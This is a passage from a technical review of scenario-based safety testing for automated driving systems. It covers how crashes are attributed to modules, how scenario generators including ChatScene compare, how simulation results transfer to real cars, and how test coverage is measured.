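If perception places a car 0.4 m too far left, the forecast will probably also be 0.4 m too far left, so the program shifts the true path by the same amount before comparing it with the forecast. This corrects for perception's errors in position but not in timing. In the late cut-in, the program would attribute the forecast error to prediction, even though the forecast was wrong because perception had reported the car late.

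The oracle for perception has a larger problem. Its formula is

error = 1 − (1/N) × Σ (D − d)/D × overlap,

where N is the number of detected objects, D is the range of perception, d is the distance to each object, and overlap is 1 for a perfect outline. With a range of 100 m, a single car 60 m away that perception outlines perfectly gives an error of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is above the threshold. A car that perception misses completely does not enter the sum at all. If the program follows the published formula, it can therefore report errors that did not happen and ignore the most dangerous kind.

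The threshold for prediction is also strict, at 0.1. Errors of roughly that size caused failures in only 1 per cent of runs in the noise experiment.

Finally, the program counts only errors in the last 0.5 s before the collision, although the definition covers every scene. In the late cut-in, the collision happens about 3 s after the lane change begins. The perception error ends after one second and the prediction error after two, so neither counts. The planning oracle might even report a planning error, because by then every possible path runs into the car.

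### What MoDitector found

MoDitector searches for scenarios in which the chosen module's error is large, the other modules' errors are small and the vehicles come close together. Wang and colleagues used four traffic situations: joining a motorway, leaving one, and turning left and right at junctions without traffic lights. Each run lasted three hours, and the numbers are averages over three repetitions:

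| Module at fault | MoDitector | BehAVExplor | AVFuzzer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.3 | 18.3 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Prediction | 75.3 | 19.3 | 25.3 | 23.3 |
| Planning | 71.7 | 34.3 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Control | 14.3 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Total | 216.7 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 69.6 |

BehAVExplor and AVFuzzer look for collisions without regard to modules, and neither did much better than random scenarios. The module score is therefore the likely reason for MoDitector's lead. When Wang and colleagues removed the score from the search for prediction failures, the number of failures found fell from 75.3 to 33. But MoDitector needs a separate run for each module, so if the other tools ran only once per traffic situation, they had a quarter of MoDitector's time.

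The small number of control failures is partly due to the scenarios. MoDitector varies the weather and the other vehicles' routes and speeds, but weather does not affect grip in CARLA. DriveFuzz adds slippery puddles, and it found a controller that accelerated increasingly hard while the wheels slipped.

To check its oracles, the team reran each scenario and replaced the blamed module's output with the correct output, starting at the module's first error in the last half second. This prevented 89.2 per cent of the crashes blamed on perception, 89.3 per cent of those blamed on prediction, and all of those blamed on planning and control.

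The perfect scores are weak evidence because the "correct" output for planning and control was to brake at once, which can prevent a crash whatever its cause. A fairer check would apply the same braking to the perception crashes and see whether they disappear too. Half a second of braking at 8 m/s² shortens a car's path by only one metre, so the crashes it prevented were probably slow or glancing ones.

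### The crashes that the definition leaves out

The definition requires every other module to be correct, so it excludes joint failures such as Autoware's bumper collision. In a preliminary study, Wang and colleagues applied the definition to the crashes that the two earlier tools had found. It excluded 47 of AVFuzzer's 98 crashes and 190 of BehAVExplor's 265.

They write that several modules typically erred in these cases, but they don't give a breakdown. Their procedure excludes a crash if two or more modules erred in the last half second, or if none did. Crashes with no error in that half second would include those where earlier errors had already ended, as in the late cut-in, and possibly those where another car drove into the ego vehicle. So at most 190 of BehAVExplor's crashes were joint failures.

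Other evidence suggests that joint failures are common. Sun and colleagues analysed 103 Apollo accidents, all in rain or snow, and found 264 causal events, or about 2.6 per accident. The vehicle went out of control to some degree in every accident. Excluding those loss-of-control events leaves 161, still more than one per accident on average.

Wang and colleagues chose this definition because a single cause is easier to repair. But a team that used only MoDitector would tune each module against its own mistakes and miss cases where two modules share a wrong assumption. Wang and colleagues plan to extend the tool to combinations of modules.

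### Finding the cause by changing one thing

*ROCAS*, by Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), starts from a crash that has already happened and reruns it with small changes. In one example, LAV, a research ADS that won a CARLA driving competition in 2021, stopped abruptly in a roundabout. The analysis has four steps:

1. The program replays the accident in the simulator.
2. It looks for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the accident without altering what happened beforehand. In the roundabout, removing a red truck is enough.
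3. It compares the messages between modules in the two runs and finds the module whose output changed first. Here that is perception.
4. It changes that module's settings until the accident disappears with the truck still there.

LAV brakes when a neural network estimates a probability above 0.1 that braking is necessary. The truck looked somewhat like a red light, which raised the estimate to about 0.2. With a higher threshold, the car drove on.

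One Apollo collision happened because a car was moving at 0.98 m/s and Apollo treated anything below 0.99 m/s as stationary. The collision no longer occurred when the car drove at 1.2 m/s or when Feng and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.5 m/s. This type accounts for 37 of the 144 accidents they studied.

The third step matters because Apollo has 1,114 settings, and no main module has more than 222 of them. Without this step, the search found no cause within 12 hours. ROCAS resolved 10 of the 12 accident types. In the other two, the ADS lacked a function, such as avoiding a car that approaches from behind, so changing its settings could not help.

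A setting that prevents one accident may cause others. To fix a case in which LAV reacted to the wrong traffic light, ROCAS raised the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so the car would drive on whenever the network was less than 90 per cent confident that it had to brake. Feng and colleagues checked their changes on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and the cars completed more of them than before. Completion is a poor check for a braking threshold, because a car that brakes less also reaches its destination more often.

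Other researchers remove messages instead of changing settings. In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) first check whether any message from the planning module broke a driving rule. If none did, they test the other modules one by one. If removing a module's faulty messages prevents the crash, they treat that module as the cause.

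### Finding the cause from a recording

Sun and colleagues' tool, ACAV, does not rerun anything. It first discards the parts of a recording that have nothing to do with the accident, which removes 62 per cent of the frames and keeps 94 per cent of the critical ones. Then it compares what the ADS expected other vehicles to do with what they did later in the recording, and asks in this order:

- Did prediction mark the other vehicle as one to ignore?
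- Did the plan avoid the vehicle's predicted path but cross its actual one? If so, prediction was wrong.
- Did the plan run into the predicted path? If so, planning was at fault.
- Was the plan safe, but the car did not follow it? If so, the car was out of control.

To measure accuracy, the team inserted eight known faults into Apollo's prediction and planning code and collected 1,206 accidents. ACAV identified the cause in 96 per cent of the accidents with prediction faults and 86 per cent of those with planning faults. Most of the misses were accidents with several related causes, and ACAV usually found some of those causes.

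None of the inserted faults was in perception, and ACAV's five types of cause don't include perception errors. In the late cut-in, ACAV would probably report a wrong prediction as the cause, and the engineers might then spend weeks improving the wrong module. Reruns are slower, but they can test whether an earlier detection would have prevented the crash.

### When two functions disagree

Some failures occur even when no module has an error. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) studies features, independent units of functionality that may each work well alone but together violate a requirement. The paper treats finding these failures as a search problem, with distance functions as the test objectives.

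For example, suppose cruise control requests gentle acceleration while emergency braking requests a full stop, and a software rule gives emergency braking priority for as long as it detects a pedestrian. If a lamp post hides the pedestrian for half a second, cruise control takes over and the car speeds up again. Testing emergency braking with cruise control switched off would not reveal this failure.

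A designer can look for such conflicts by listing the features and, for each pair, building a scene that triggers both. Ten features give 45 pairs. Waymo's school bus failures may have come from such a conflict.

The same group later published *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems* (2020). According to Shaw and colleagues, the method finds rules with the wrong order or conditions and rearranges them until the failures disappear.

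### The age of the systems tested

Most of this evidence comes from old software:

| Study | ADS tested |
|---|---|
| DriveFuzz (2022) | Autoware, Behavior Agent |
| ACAV (2024) | Apollo 7.0, released in 2021 |
| ROCAS (2024) | Apollo 7.0, LAV |
| MoDitector (2025) | Pylot |

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same version of Apollo. The researchers extracted 80 possible changes between driving modes, such as from following a lane to turning at a traffic light, from Apollo's planning code. They combined the changes they could simulate with 32 types of behaviour by other vehicles, based on the standard ISO 34502. In 20,635 tests, they found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced by hand to 15 root causes. They patched four of the causes, and those problems disappeared.

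This is stronger evidence than a replayed crash because the repairs confirm the diagnosis. The raw count again includes many repeats, with about 35 hazardous behaviours per cause.

The bugs in Apollo 7.0 are weak evidence about the cars companies operate today, and fixing them would help few people. The methods depend less on the version and need a simulator, recorded messages and modules with separate outputs.

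### Designing scenarios for diagnosis

ROCAS finds its comparison run after a crash, but a designer can plan comparisons in advance. The simplest is a pair of scenarios that differ in one factor. For the cut-in, there are two factors, and the table gives the braking that the ego vehicle needs in each case:

| | 20 m gap | 8 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| No glare | 1.9 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² |
| Glare | 2.9 m/s² | 10 m/s² (collision) |

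Only the combination of the sun and the gap leads to a crash. A tester who ran just the easiest and the hardest case would not know whether the sun, the gap, or both caused the crash.

Each case needs several runs. Suppose the ADS crashes in 30 per cent of runs, with or without glare. If an engineer does one run with glare and one without, there is a 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 per cent chance that only the glare run ends in a crash. The engineer would then blame glare for a crash it did not cause.

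Once a case fails reliably, the tester can replace one module's output with the correct output and run the case again. The tester should start with perception and work forwards, because correcting a later module's output can hide an earlier error. In the late cut-in, for example, correct detections, a correct forecast or an early braking plan would each prevent the crash, even if the error came from perception. The first replacement that prevents the crash shows which module probably introduced the error.

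Ground truth can also give the ADS information that its sensors could not provide. The simulator's data include the pedestrian behind the van, so perfect detections would let the ego vehicle respond to someone no sensor could detect, and the tester would wrongly blame perception. The tester should supply only the objects that the sensors could have detected. For prediction, the recorded future paths are correct only if the other road users follow fixed plans, because road users who react will move differently once the ego vehicle does.

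The designer can also choose features that put pressure on one particular connection between modules. The triggering conditions from the earlier section are useful here:

| Connection | Feature that strains it | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors to perception | Glare, fog, a dark object at night | A detection comes late or flickers |
| Perception to prediction | A car that appears from behind a truck | Prediction has too little history |
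| Prediction to planning | A pedestrian who stops halfway across | Planning relies on a path that no longer holds |
| Planning to control | A puddle on a bend | The car cannot follow the plan |
| Control to perception | A sharp turn beside a fence | The car leaves its path and sees an unfamiliar view |

The designer should change as little else as possible, to keep the other connections easy. A pedestrian who stops halfway should be clearly visible in good light, so that a crash points to prediction or planning. Tests that give the ADS the true positions of all objects, as LawBreaker and DoppelTest do, can't reveal failures in the first two rows.

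### One network instead of four modules

Many of these methods don't work if the ADS is an end-to-end network. Feng and colleagues state that ROCAS could still find the truck in such a system, but not the responsible module or setting. Wang and colleagues tested only modular software. Shaw and colleagues found 15 papers on debugging an ADS up to February 2025, and excluded end-to-end systems from their review because such systems are black boxes.

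LAV is a partial test case, because one of its networks both plans the ego vehicle's path and predicts the paths of other vehicles. ROCAS explained four types of LAV accident, each time finding a threshold that a programmer had written in the code around the networks. It did not explain why a network mistook a truck for a red light. ROCAS would have less to find in a system with fewer hand-written thresholds.

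Some failures should become rarer when a single network is trained on whole drives. Autoware's bumper collision happened because two pieces of code treated the car as a point, and such a network doesn't rely on programmers to agree on how separate modules represent the car. Joint training can also preserve uncertainty. A modular ADS may drop a faint detection that falls below some threshold, while a jointly trained network can pass it on so that the car slows down a little.

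The late detection remains possible, though, and engineers have fewer places to look for it. The network may also output a list of detected objects, but that list need not determine the car's path. The network may list the pedestrian correctly and still drive on, and correcting a wrong list may not change the path. Replacing a module's output with the truth therefore no longer works as a test.

Paired scenarios still work, because engineers need to observe only the car's behaviour. They can run the same cut-in with and without glare, or with a red truck and then a white one, and measure how the planned path changes. They can also use the pair to look inside the network, by copying one layer's activations from the run without glare into the run with glare and checking whether the car now brakes in time. Researchers use this technique, called activation patching, to study language models. It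 can locate the layer at which the two runs diverge, but a layer has no fixed job such as detection or planning, so the engineers still have to work out what went wrong there.

Modular and end-to-end systems also need different repairs. In Apollo, an engineer can change a threshold from 0.99 to 0.5 m/s. In an end-to-end network, the usual remedy is more training on similar scenes, which may change the car's behaviour elsewhere, so the team has to rerun its other scenarios, including those unrelated to glare.

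## Do scenarios designed from knowledge find failures that other methods miss?

Different ways of choosing tests can reveal different faults. Few researchers have run several methods against the same driving systems in the same simulator, which is necessary to learn whether knowledge-based design has an advantage. In those experiments, knowledge-based scenarios caused at least as many crashes as adversarial ones. As starting points for an automated search, however, scenarios built from traffic rules did little better than random ones. Almost none of the systems tested resembles a commercial robotaxi.

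### Rules and optimisers in SafeBench

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *SafeBench*, built a platform on the CARLA simulator for comparing scenario generators. Its results are now mainly history, but later tools still use its design. The team took eight situations from NHTSA's list of what typically happens before a crash, such as a lane change or a left turn across traffic, and prepared ten routes for each. Four programs then chose the details:

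| Generator | Family | How it chooses | Collision rate | Scenarios that crashed at least two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-collide | Adversarial | Learns starting positions by trial and error | 48.9% | 60.1% |
| AdvSim | Adversarial | An optimiser alters other vehicles' paths | 62.0% | 73.1% |
| Carla Scenario Generator | Knowledge-based | Rules, plus a grid search over parameters | 67.0% | 85.5% |
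| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | Knowledge-based | An optimiser works within explicit constraints | 73.4% | 82.1% |

In each of the eight situations, one of the knowledge-based generators had the highest collision rate, though in one case it led by only one percentage point. The last column is more useful to a tester because the team ran every scenario on four driving agents, and a scenario in which several of them crash probably exposes a common weakness rather than a quirk of the agent the generator targeted.

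SafeBench's names for its families of scenario generators are misleading. The most successful "knowledge-based" generator is an optimiser constrained by rules, and the two adversarial generators also used expert knowledge, because all four generators started from the same eight situations, which NHTSA had drawn from crashes. SafeBench therefore compares ways of choosing speeds and positions within those situations, and does not test whether experts think of situations that an optimiser would never reach.

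The adversarial side was also weak. Learning-to-collide was designed for one of the eight situations, meeting an obstacle while turning, and Xu and colleagues adapted it to the other seven. It did worst in the situation it was designed for, with a collision rate of only 14 per cent.

The clearest result is that the dangerous scenarios revealed a difference between agents that ordinary driving did not. The best three agents on ordinary driving had nearly equal overall scores (0.833, 0.830 and 0.819 out of 1). On the dangerous scenarios they scored 0.497, 0.518 and 0.622, so the third-best agent became the best by a wide margin.

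### ChatScene and the knowledge in a language model

Zhang, Xu and Li (2024), in *ChatScene*, replaced the human expert with a language model and tested the result on SafeBench. It is an early example of a now common approach. The system works in four steps:

1. The language model writes a short description of a dangerous situation, for example a car that brakes suddenly as the ego vehicle approaches.
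2. It splits the description into the other road user's behaviour, the shape of the road and the starting positions.
3. For each part, a program retrieves the closest match from a library of Scenic code, which GPT-4 had helped to write and people had corrected.
4. The program assembles the code, runs it with varied speeds and distances, and narrows the ranges towards the values that caused collisions.

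ChatScene reached a collision rate of 83.1 per cent, averaged over three agents, compared with 67.6 per cent for the best of the four SafeBench generators. Part of this lead probably comes from step 4 and from selection. For each route and each description from the language model, the program searched for the most dangerous versions by running 50 simulations and keeping the two collisions with the lowest overall scores.

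The ChatScene experiment also changed the order of the older generators. The constrained optimiser beat the Carla Scenario Generator by 73.4 to 67.0 per cent in SafeBench, but lost to it by 62.7 to 67.6 per cent in the ChatScene experiment. Both experiments used the same platform and eight situations, but different sets of agents and selections of scenes. If such changes can reverse a ranking, a lead of a few points in a single paper is weak evidence that one generator is better.

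A training experiment comes closer to showing what other methods miss. The researchers trained one agent further on scenes from each generator in turn, then tested it on new routes with scenes from all five generators:

| Further training on scenes from | Collision rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 55.9% |
| AdvSim | 21.6% |
| Learning-to-collide | 21.0% |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 17.6% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 13.5% |
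| ChatScene | 4.3% |

An agent trained on scenes from the two adversarial generators still crashed in about a fifth of the test scenes, so those generators' scenes had missed some weaknesses. ChatScene's scenes missed fewer. However, ChatScene had an advantage because its own scenes were part of the test. The figures are also for the best version saved during training.

ScenePilot's 2026 comparison with ChatScene gives ChatScene the same 83.1 per cent as in 2024, so that figure may be the old result rather than a new measurement. Other studies from 2025 and 2026, such as those of MoDitector and EVITA, mostly compare search methods and do not isolate the contribution of expert knowledge.

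### How good starting scenarios help a search

A fuzzer alters existing scenarios automatically, so it needs some to start from. *LawBreaker* started from ten hand-designed scenarios. In *Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Tu, Niu and colleagues (2025) examined how much the starting scenarios matter.

TrafficComposer takes a written description and a photograph of a street. A language model extracts the weather, speeds and manoeuvres from the text, and two vision models find the vehicles and lanes in the picture. Its developers wrote correct descriptions of 120 scenes by hand and counted the edits needed to make the tool's output match them. By this measure TrafficComposer was 97.0 per cent accurate, compared with 74.3 per cent for TARGET, an earlier tool that reads only text.

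Tu and colleagues then gave both versions of the same scenes to two fuzzers, LawBreaker for Apollo and DriveFuzz for the other systems. Each run lasted six hours, and the table shows the average number of crashes and rule violations over ten runs:

| ADS | Less accurate scenarios | More accurate scenarios | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 24.2 | 39.1 | 62% |
| Autoware | 23.6 | 41.6 | 76% |
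| MMFN | 21.0 | 43.8 | 109% |
| TransFuser | 28.6 | 45.1 | 58% |
| Roach | 41.4 | 48.3 | 17% |
| Behavior Agent | 41.4 | 55.2 | 33% |

The reported range of increases, 33 to 109 per cent, does not fit the row for Roach. The value 41.4 appears twice in a row, so one is probably a copying error.

The increase may come from the number of road users in each scene rather than from accuracy. The written descriptions cover only the two or three most relevant road users, while the full scenes contain 7.8 on average. A tool that reads only the text therefore produces emptier roads, where a car has fewer things to hit. A fairer test would keep the number of vehicles constant and put some in the wrong lane.

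Traffic density doesn't fully explain the results, however. LawBreaker's own ten scenarios, which experts designed by hand, contain about seven other road users each. They led to only 22.1 failures in Apollo, while TrafficComposer's scenarios, which were copied from real streets, led to 39.1.

Scenarios built from traffic rules did no better. The team also drew starting scenarios at random from the 98 that TARGET built from the Texas driver's handbook. With ten of these, LawBreaker found an average of 21.8 failures in Apollo. On the other five systems, the handbook scenarios led to between 4 per cent fewer and 19 per cent more failures than DriveFuzz's random starting scenarios. One possible reason is that a scenario about giving way is much less useful if the fuzzer checks mainly for collisions and a few simple violations.

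The team judged the ADS under test to be at fault in 80 to 88 per cent of the failures, depending on the system. The rest included rear-end collisions by other vehicles and cases where pedestrians suddenly appeared on a motorway.

### Hand-designed interactions as public benchmarks

The NHTSA list behind SafeBench also shaped the best-known public tests. The 2019 CARLA challenge included simulator scenarios based on the list, and Zhang and colleagues took ChatScene's eight situations from it. The challenge grew into the CARLA Leaderboard, where developers submit a driving system and the organisers run it on routes they keep secret. Along each route, hand-designed interactions start as the ego vehicle approaches.

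The main result is a driving score. The original formula multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for every infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

The second version of the Leaderboard has routes several kilometres long and many more kinds of interaction. Penalties multiply along a route, so six collisions with vehicles, for example, leave 0.6⁶, or less than 5 per cent, of the score. The leading entries in 2024 scored below 10 out of 100, and scores that low make it hard to tell which interactions a system can handle.

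Bench2Drive, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published in 2024, uses the same simulator but tests each type of interaction separately. It has 220 short routes, five for each of 44 types, such as a cut-in or a detour around an obstacle. An engineer can therefore see, for example, that a system merges well but fails at overtaking. Early end-to-end systems scored below 50, but TransFuser v6 had reached about 95 by December 2025.

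At a score of 95, the benchmark can no longer distinguish the best systems. The score doesn't show that they can handle nearly all interactions, because the official training data contain the same 44 types as the test. Once developers know which situations experts have chosen, they train for them, and the test then measures how well that training worked. The scenarios remain useful for checking that a new version of a system has not become worse.

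### From simulation to a real car

All the results so far come from simulators, which can mislead in two ways. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls these false confidence, when the simulator misses failures that the real car has, and false alarms, when the simulator shows failures that the real car does not have.

The clearest test is an experiment at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) wrote a scenario in Scenic in which the ego vehicle turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian sets off, how far the pedestrian walks before stopping, and how long the stop lasts.

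The team built a detailed copy of the site in the LGSVL simulator and ran 1,294 variants with Apollo 3.5. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. About 2 per cent of the runs were unsafe. The researchers then chose seven variants and repeated them with a real Lincoln that ran the same software and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform:

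| Result in simulation | Variants | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe variants | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the top row, the car hit the dummy. If simulation had no predictive value, the chance of five or more of the six unsafe runs falling in that row would be about 1 per cent. This calculation treats the runs as independent, which overstates the evidence, since several repeat the same variant.

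Choosing variants by simulation also saved a lot of track time. If unsafe runs were as rare on the track as in simulation, eight randomly chosen runs would have had only a 15 per cent chance of including an unsafe one. Setting up the scenario took about eight people half a day, and the runs took another half day.

Five clean runs are not enough to establish safety, because a car that fails in 45 per cent of runs would still pass all five about one time in 20. In one of the intermediate runs, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation.

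The track results also varied between identical tests. For one variant, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. Some of this variation arose because a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. Apollo does not behave identically each time, so repeated simulations of one test also varied, though less.

A scenario can be unsafe both in simulation and on the track because of different faults. When Fremont and colleagues replayed the six unsafe track runs, they attributed four to planning, one to prediction and one to perception. In one run, Apollo stopped detecting the pedestrian dummy for at least a second and hit it. In another run of the same variant, it kept switching between giving way and going first. If an engineer had repaired only the planning fault, the car could still have hit the pedestrian.

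### Which kinds of failure transfer

Later work suggests that the answer depends on the module. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles. They ran matching tests in four set-ups, with both a modular and an end-to-end driving system:

| Set-up | The car's motion | What the sensors deliver |
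|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with virtual obstacles added |
| Real driving | Real | Real |

Differences in sensor data changed the car's behaviour more than differences in how it moves, so putting a real car into a simulated world helped only partly. Mixed reality came closest to real driving and was the only substitute that reproduced the real car's failures. The tests used a model car in a laboratory, without motorway speeds, rain or low sun, so the results may not hold for a full-size vehicle.

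*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, similarly found that engineers judge a simulator by how well it suits the purpose of the test. A simulator that is good enough for testing planning and control may be unsuitable for testing perception, because shadows, reflections and materials are hard to reproduce.

Some knowledge-based scenarios, such as a cut-in or a hesitating pedestrian, mostly test how the car responds to other road users, so a failure in simulation is reasonably good evidence of a real one. Others, such as glare, a wet road or a dark object at night, test the sensors, and for these a designer should plan from the start to confirm the result on a track or in mixed reality.

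Researchers rarely check directly whether a car that fails a test in simulation would also fail it on the road. A 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues covered 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or the output of perception, and 96 compared driving behaviour such as speeds and paths. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions or the time left before one. A simulated image may look realistic, and a simulated car may follow nearly the right path, but neither shows that the car would fail the same tests on the road.

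### Why the results are hard to compare

Each common measure rewards something different:

| Measure | What raises it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | Keeping only the scenarios that crash a trial agent | Whether all the crashes have one cause |
| Rule violations | Long drives without a crash | Violations that the car would have committed after it crashed |
| Diversity of paths | Starting the same manoeuvre earlier or later | Whether the encounters really differ |
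| Failures found in a fixed time | Many slight variants of one failure | The number of separate faults |

ChatScene's results show the conflict between the first two rows. Its scenarios had the highest collision rate, but the agents ran fewer red lights in them than in the other generators' scenarios (0.18 per run against 0.30 to 0.33). This is because crashes stopped the agents before they could reach as many traffic lights. They completed only 54 per cent of their routes on average, against 73 to 75 per cent in the other generators' scenarios.

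A generator can also have a high collision rate but low diversity. When the ego vehicle had to pass another vehicle in the ChatScene experiment, three of the four older generators had a diversity of zero, meaning the vehicle meant to endanger it moved identically in all their scenes. Their collision rates were still between 82 and 87 per cent. ChatScene measured diversity as the average distance between the other road users' positions at the same moment in two scenes. Under this measure, the same encounter two seconds later counts as a different one, as it does in the parameter-based search that Javanmardi and colleagues tested.

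Researchers also pursue different goals. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021), which covers 32 studies, distinguishes tools that look for a first failure, as many failures as possible, or the most severe failure. A tool built to find a first failure can stop after one crash, so it will look poor in a count of failures.

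Zhou and colleagues found complaints about the lack of standard measures in all ten earlier surveys they examined. They propose scoring each method on its academic influence, the availability of its code and data, and its coverage of the ODD, but none of these scores measures how many failures a method finds.

Some claims about whole families of methods rest on little data. Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025) write in *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* that traditional methods, including knowledge-driven ones, often produce limited diversity and unrealistic cases. On ChatScene's diversity measure, the rule-based Carla Scenario Generator scored 0.51, about the same as the two adversarial programs (0.34 and 0.59). The constrained optimiser scored 1.69 and ChatScene 4.57, so scores varied far more within the knowledge-based family than between families.

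*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) used simple mathematical models to compare scenario-based testing as a whole with driving many miles, and found that neither was better under all conditions.

A better comparison would count the distinct faults each method found and how many of those no other method found. Repairing each fault, as the SafePlanner team did with four of the faults it found in Apollo, would confirm that the fault was real. SafeBench and ChatScene report rates, which don't show whether crashes from different generators have the same causes.

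The choice of driving systems limits the conclusions even more. The agents in SafeBench's main tests received the same four numbers as the simple programs in the ScenePilot experiment, and only one of them, whether a vehicle is in front, concerns other traffic. These agents have no information about a pedestrian approaching from the side, so they will "fail" in almost any scenario that includes one. Apollo and Autoware are more realistic, and in the TrafficComposer experiment they failed in only 7 and 9 of the 120 scenarios before any fuzzing, while CARLA's simple Behavior Agent failed in 27. For a commercial system, the differences between test methods could be smaller still, or they could be larger if only carefully designed scenarios can make it fail. To settle this, a company would have to run several methods on its own ADS and publish the results.

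## Can a set of designed scenarios be complete enough to support a safety decision?

A developer who calls a set of test scenarios complete may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can fail for the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| The tests include every combination in the designer's model | A list of parameters and values, and a count | The listed gaps are 5, 20, 40 and 60 m, and the ADS fails at 12 m |
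| The model includes everything that matters in the ODD | Recorded traffic, crash reports and experts from outside the team | The model has no motorcycles riding between lanes |
| The developer knows the risk in real traffic | The frequency of each situation, the failure rate in it, an allowance for unknown situations and an accurate simulator | Every test passes, but nobody knows how often drivers cut in at 12 m on a wet road |

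A tester can truthfully claim to have tested every combination just by shrinking the model. If the model has only one gap, one speed and one type of weather, a single test covers every combination.

### Counting what the tests include

Coverage is the share of relevant situations, counted in some stated way, that a set of tests includes. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) takes two conditions for a useful measure from earlier work on testing robots. The measure must give a percentage, and 100 per cent must be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven and failures found don't qualify, because neither has a known maximum.

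One of their own measures works with categories, such as "cut-in", and tags, such as "truck" or "slower vehicle". It is

coverage(n) = (1 / (n × number of tags × number of categories)) × Σ min(n, N),

where N is the number of collected scenarios in one category with one tag, and the sum runs over all pairs of category and tag. The designer chooses n, the number of examples that is enough for a pair.

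The group tried 18 tags and 10 categories on highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. The rarest of the 180 pairs, which occurred 12 times, was a lane change by the ego vehicle, with a vehicle behind it in the next lane, while another vehicle moved to the right. When each pair needed n = 10 examples, coverage was 100 per cent. For n = 100, this pair is only 12 per cent covered, so total coverage falls below 100 per cent. Whether the recordings count as complete therefore depends on the choice of n.

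Researchers have seldom checked such percentages against real driving. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 86 papers from 2017 to 2020 on finding critical scenarios, distinguish three kinds of coverage: how much of the given scenario space a method explores, what share of the critical scenarios in that space it finds, and what share of the system's weaknesses and triggering conditions it finds. They consider the weaknesses most important for safety but found no explicit measure for them. Most of the papers used a case study to show that the method could find dangerous scenarios, and the review reports no validation of the coverage figures. One study came closest by comparing its catalogue of pre-crash situations with a driving database and existing test regulations.

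How to argue that testing is complete was still an open question in 2026. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked staff at a large car manufacturer which testing problems mattered most. How to argue completeness for an end-to-end system tied for first among 12 questions, scoring 4.4 out of 5. Their search on that question returned 159 different papers, of which only one was relevant. It describes a tool that collects real examples of manoeuvres and learns which parameter values occur together, to generate plausible variations. The practitioners liked the tool but could not say what level of coverage to aim for, what level was achievable, how to measure coverage or how it related to safety.

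This was a quick search limited to end-to-end systems, so it doesn't show that nobody works on coverage. But *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a paper on conventional scenario testing, reaches a similar view. It cites earlier work that found no systematic way to set meaningful coverage in combinatorial testing, the method used to create the 16 pairwise tests of the cut-in.

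### Checking an expert catalogue against recorded traffic

Recorded traffic can reveal what a scenario catalogue leaves out. De Gelder and colleagues treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in the highD recordings as the ego vehicle in turn, and used a program to search for their 10 scenario categories. It found more than 200,000 scenarios, but about a quarter of all moments fit none of the categories.

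In those moments, either there was no other vehicle nearby or none was doing anything on the list. Adding one category, "no vehicle ahead", raised coverage to 100 per cent. This gap was harmless, but the procedure is useful because it gives engineers specific moments to examine.

A second measure counts vehicles instead of moments. Every vehicle within 10 m ahead in the ego vehicle's lane was a main participant in some scenario. A much smaller share of vehicles in other lanes or behind were main participants, since only one scenario category has a main participant that can stay behind the ego vehicle throughout. A designer might therefore add a scenario with a car approaching fast from behind.

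The coverage percentage can also be misleading. De Gelder and colleagues point out that a category as broad as "driving on a motorway" covers every moment without showing what happens in it. A program that wrongly detects cut-ins also raises the percentage.

Recordings can reveal gaps in a scenario catalogue only for the traffic and conditions they contain. The highD drones flew by day in good weather, so their data can show that a catalogue lacks a manoeuvre but not that it lacks fog. Catalogues built from data have the same limit. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which extracts concrete scenarios from highD to fit UN Regulation 157, notes that expert catalogues may not resemble real traffic, and that how complete machine-learned ones are depends on the situations in the data.

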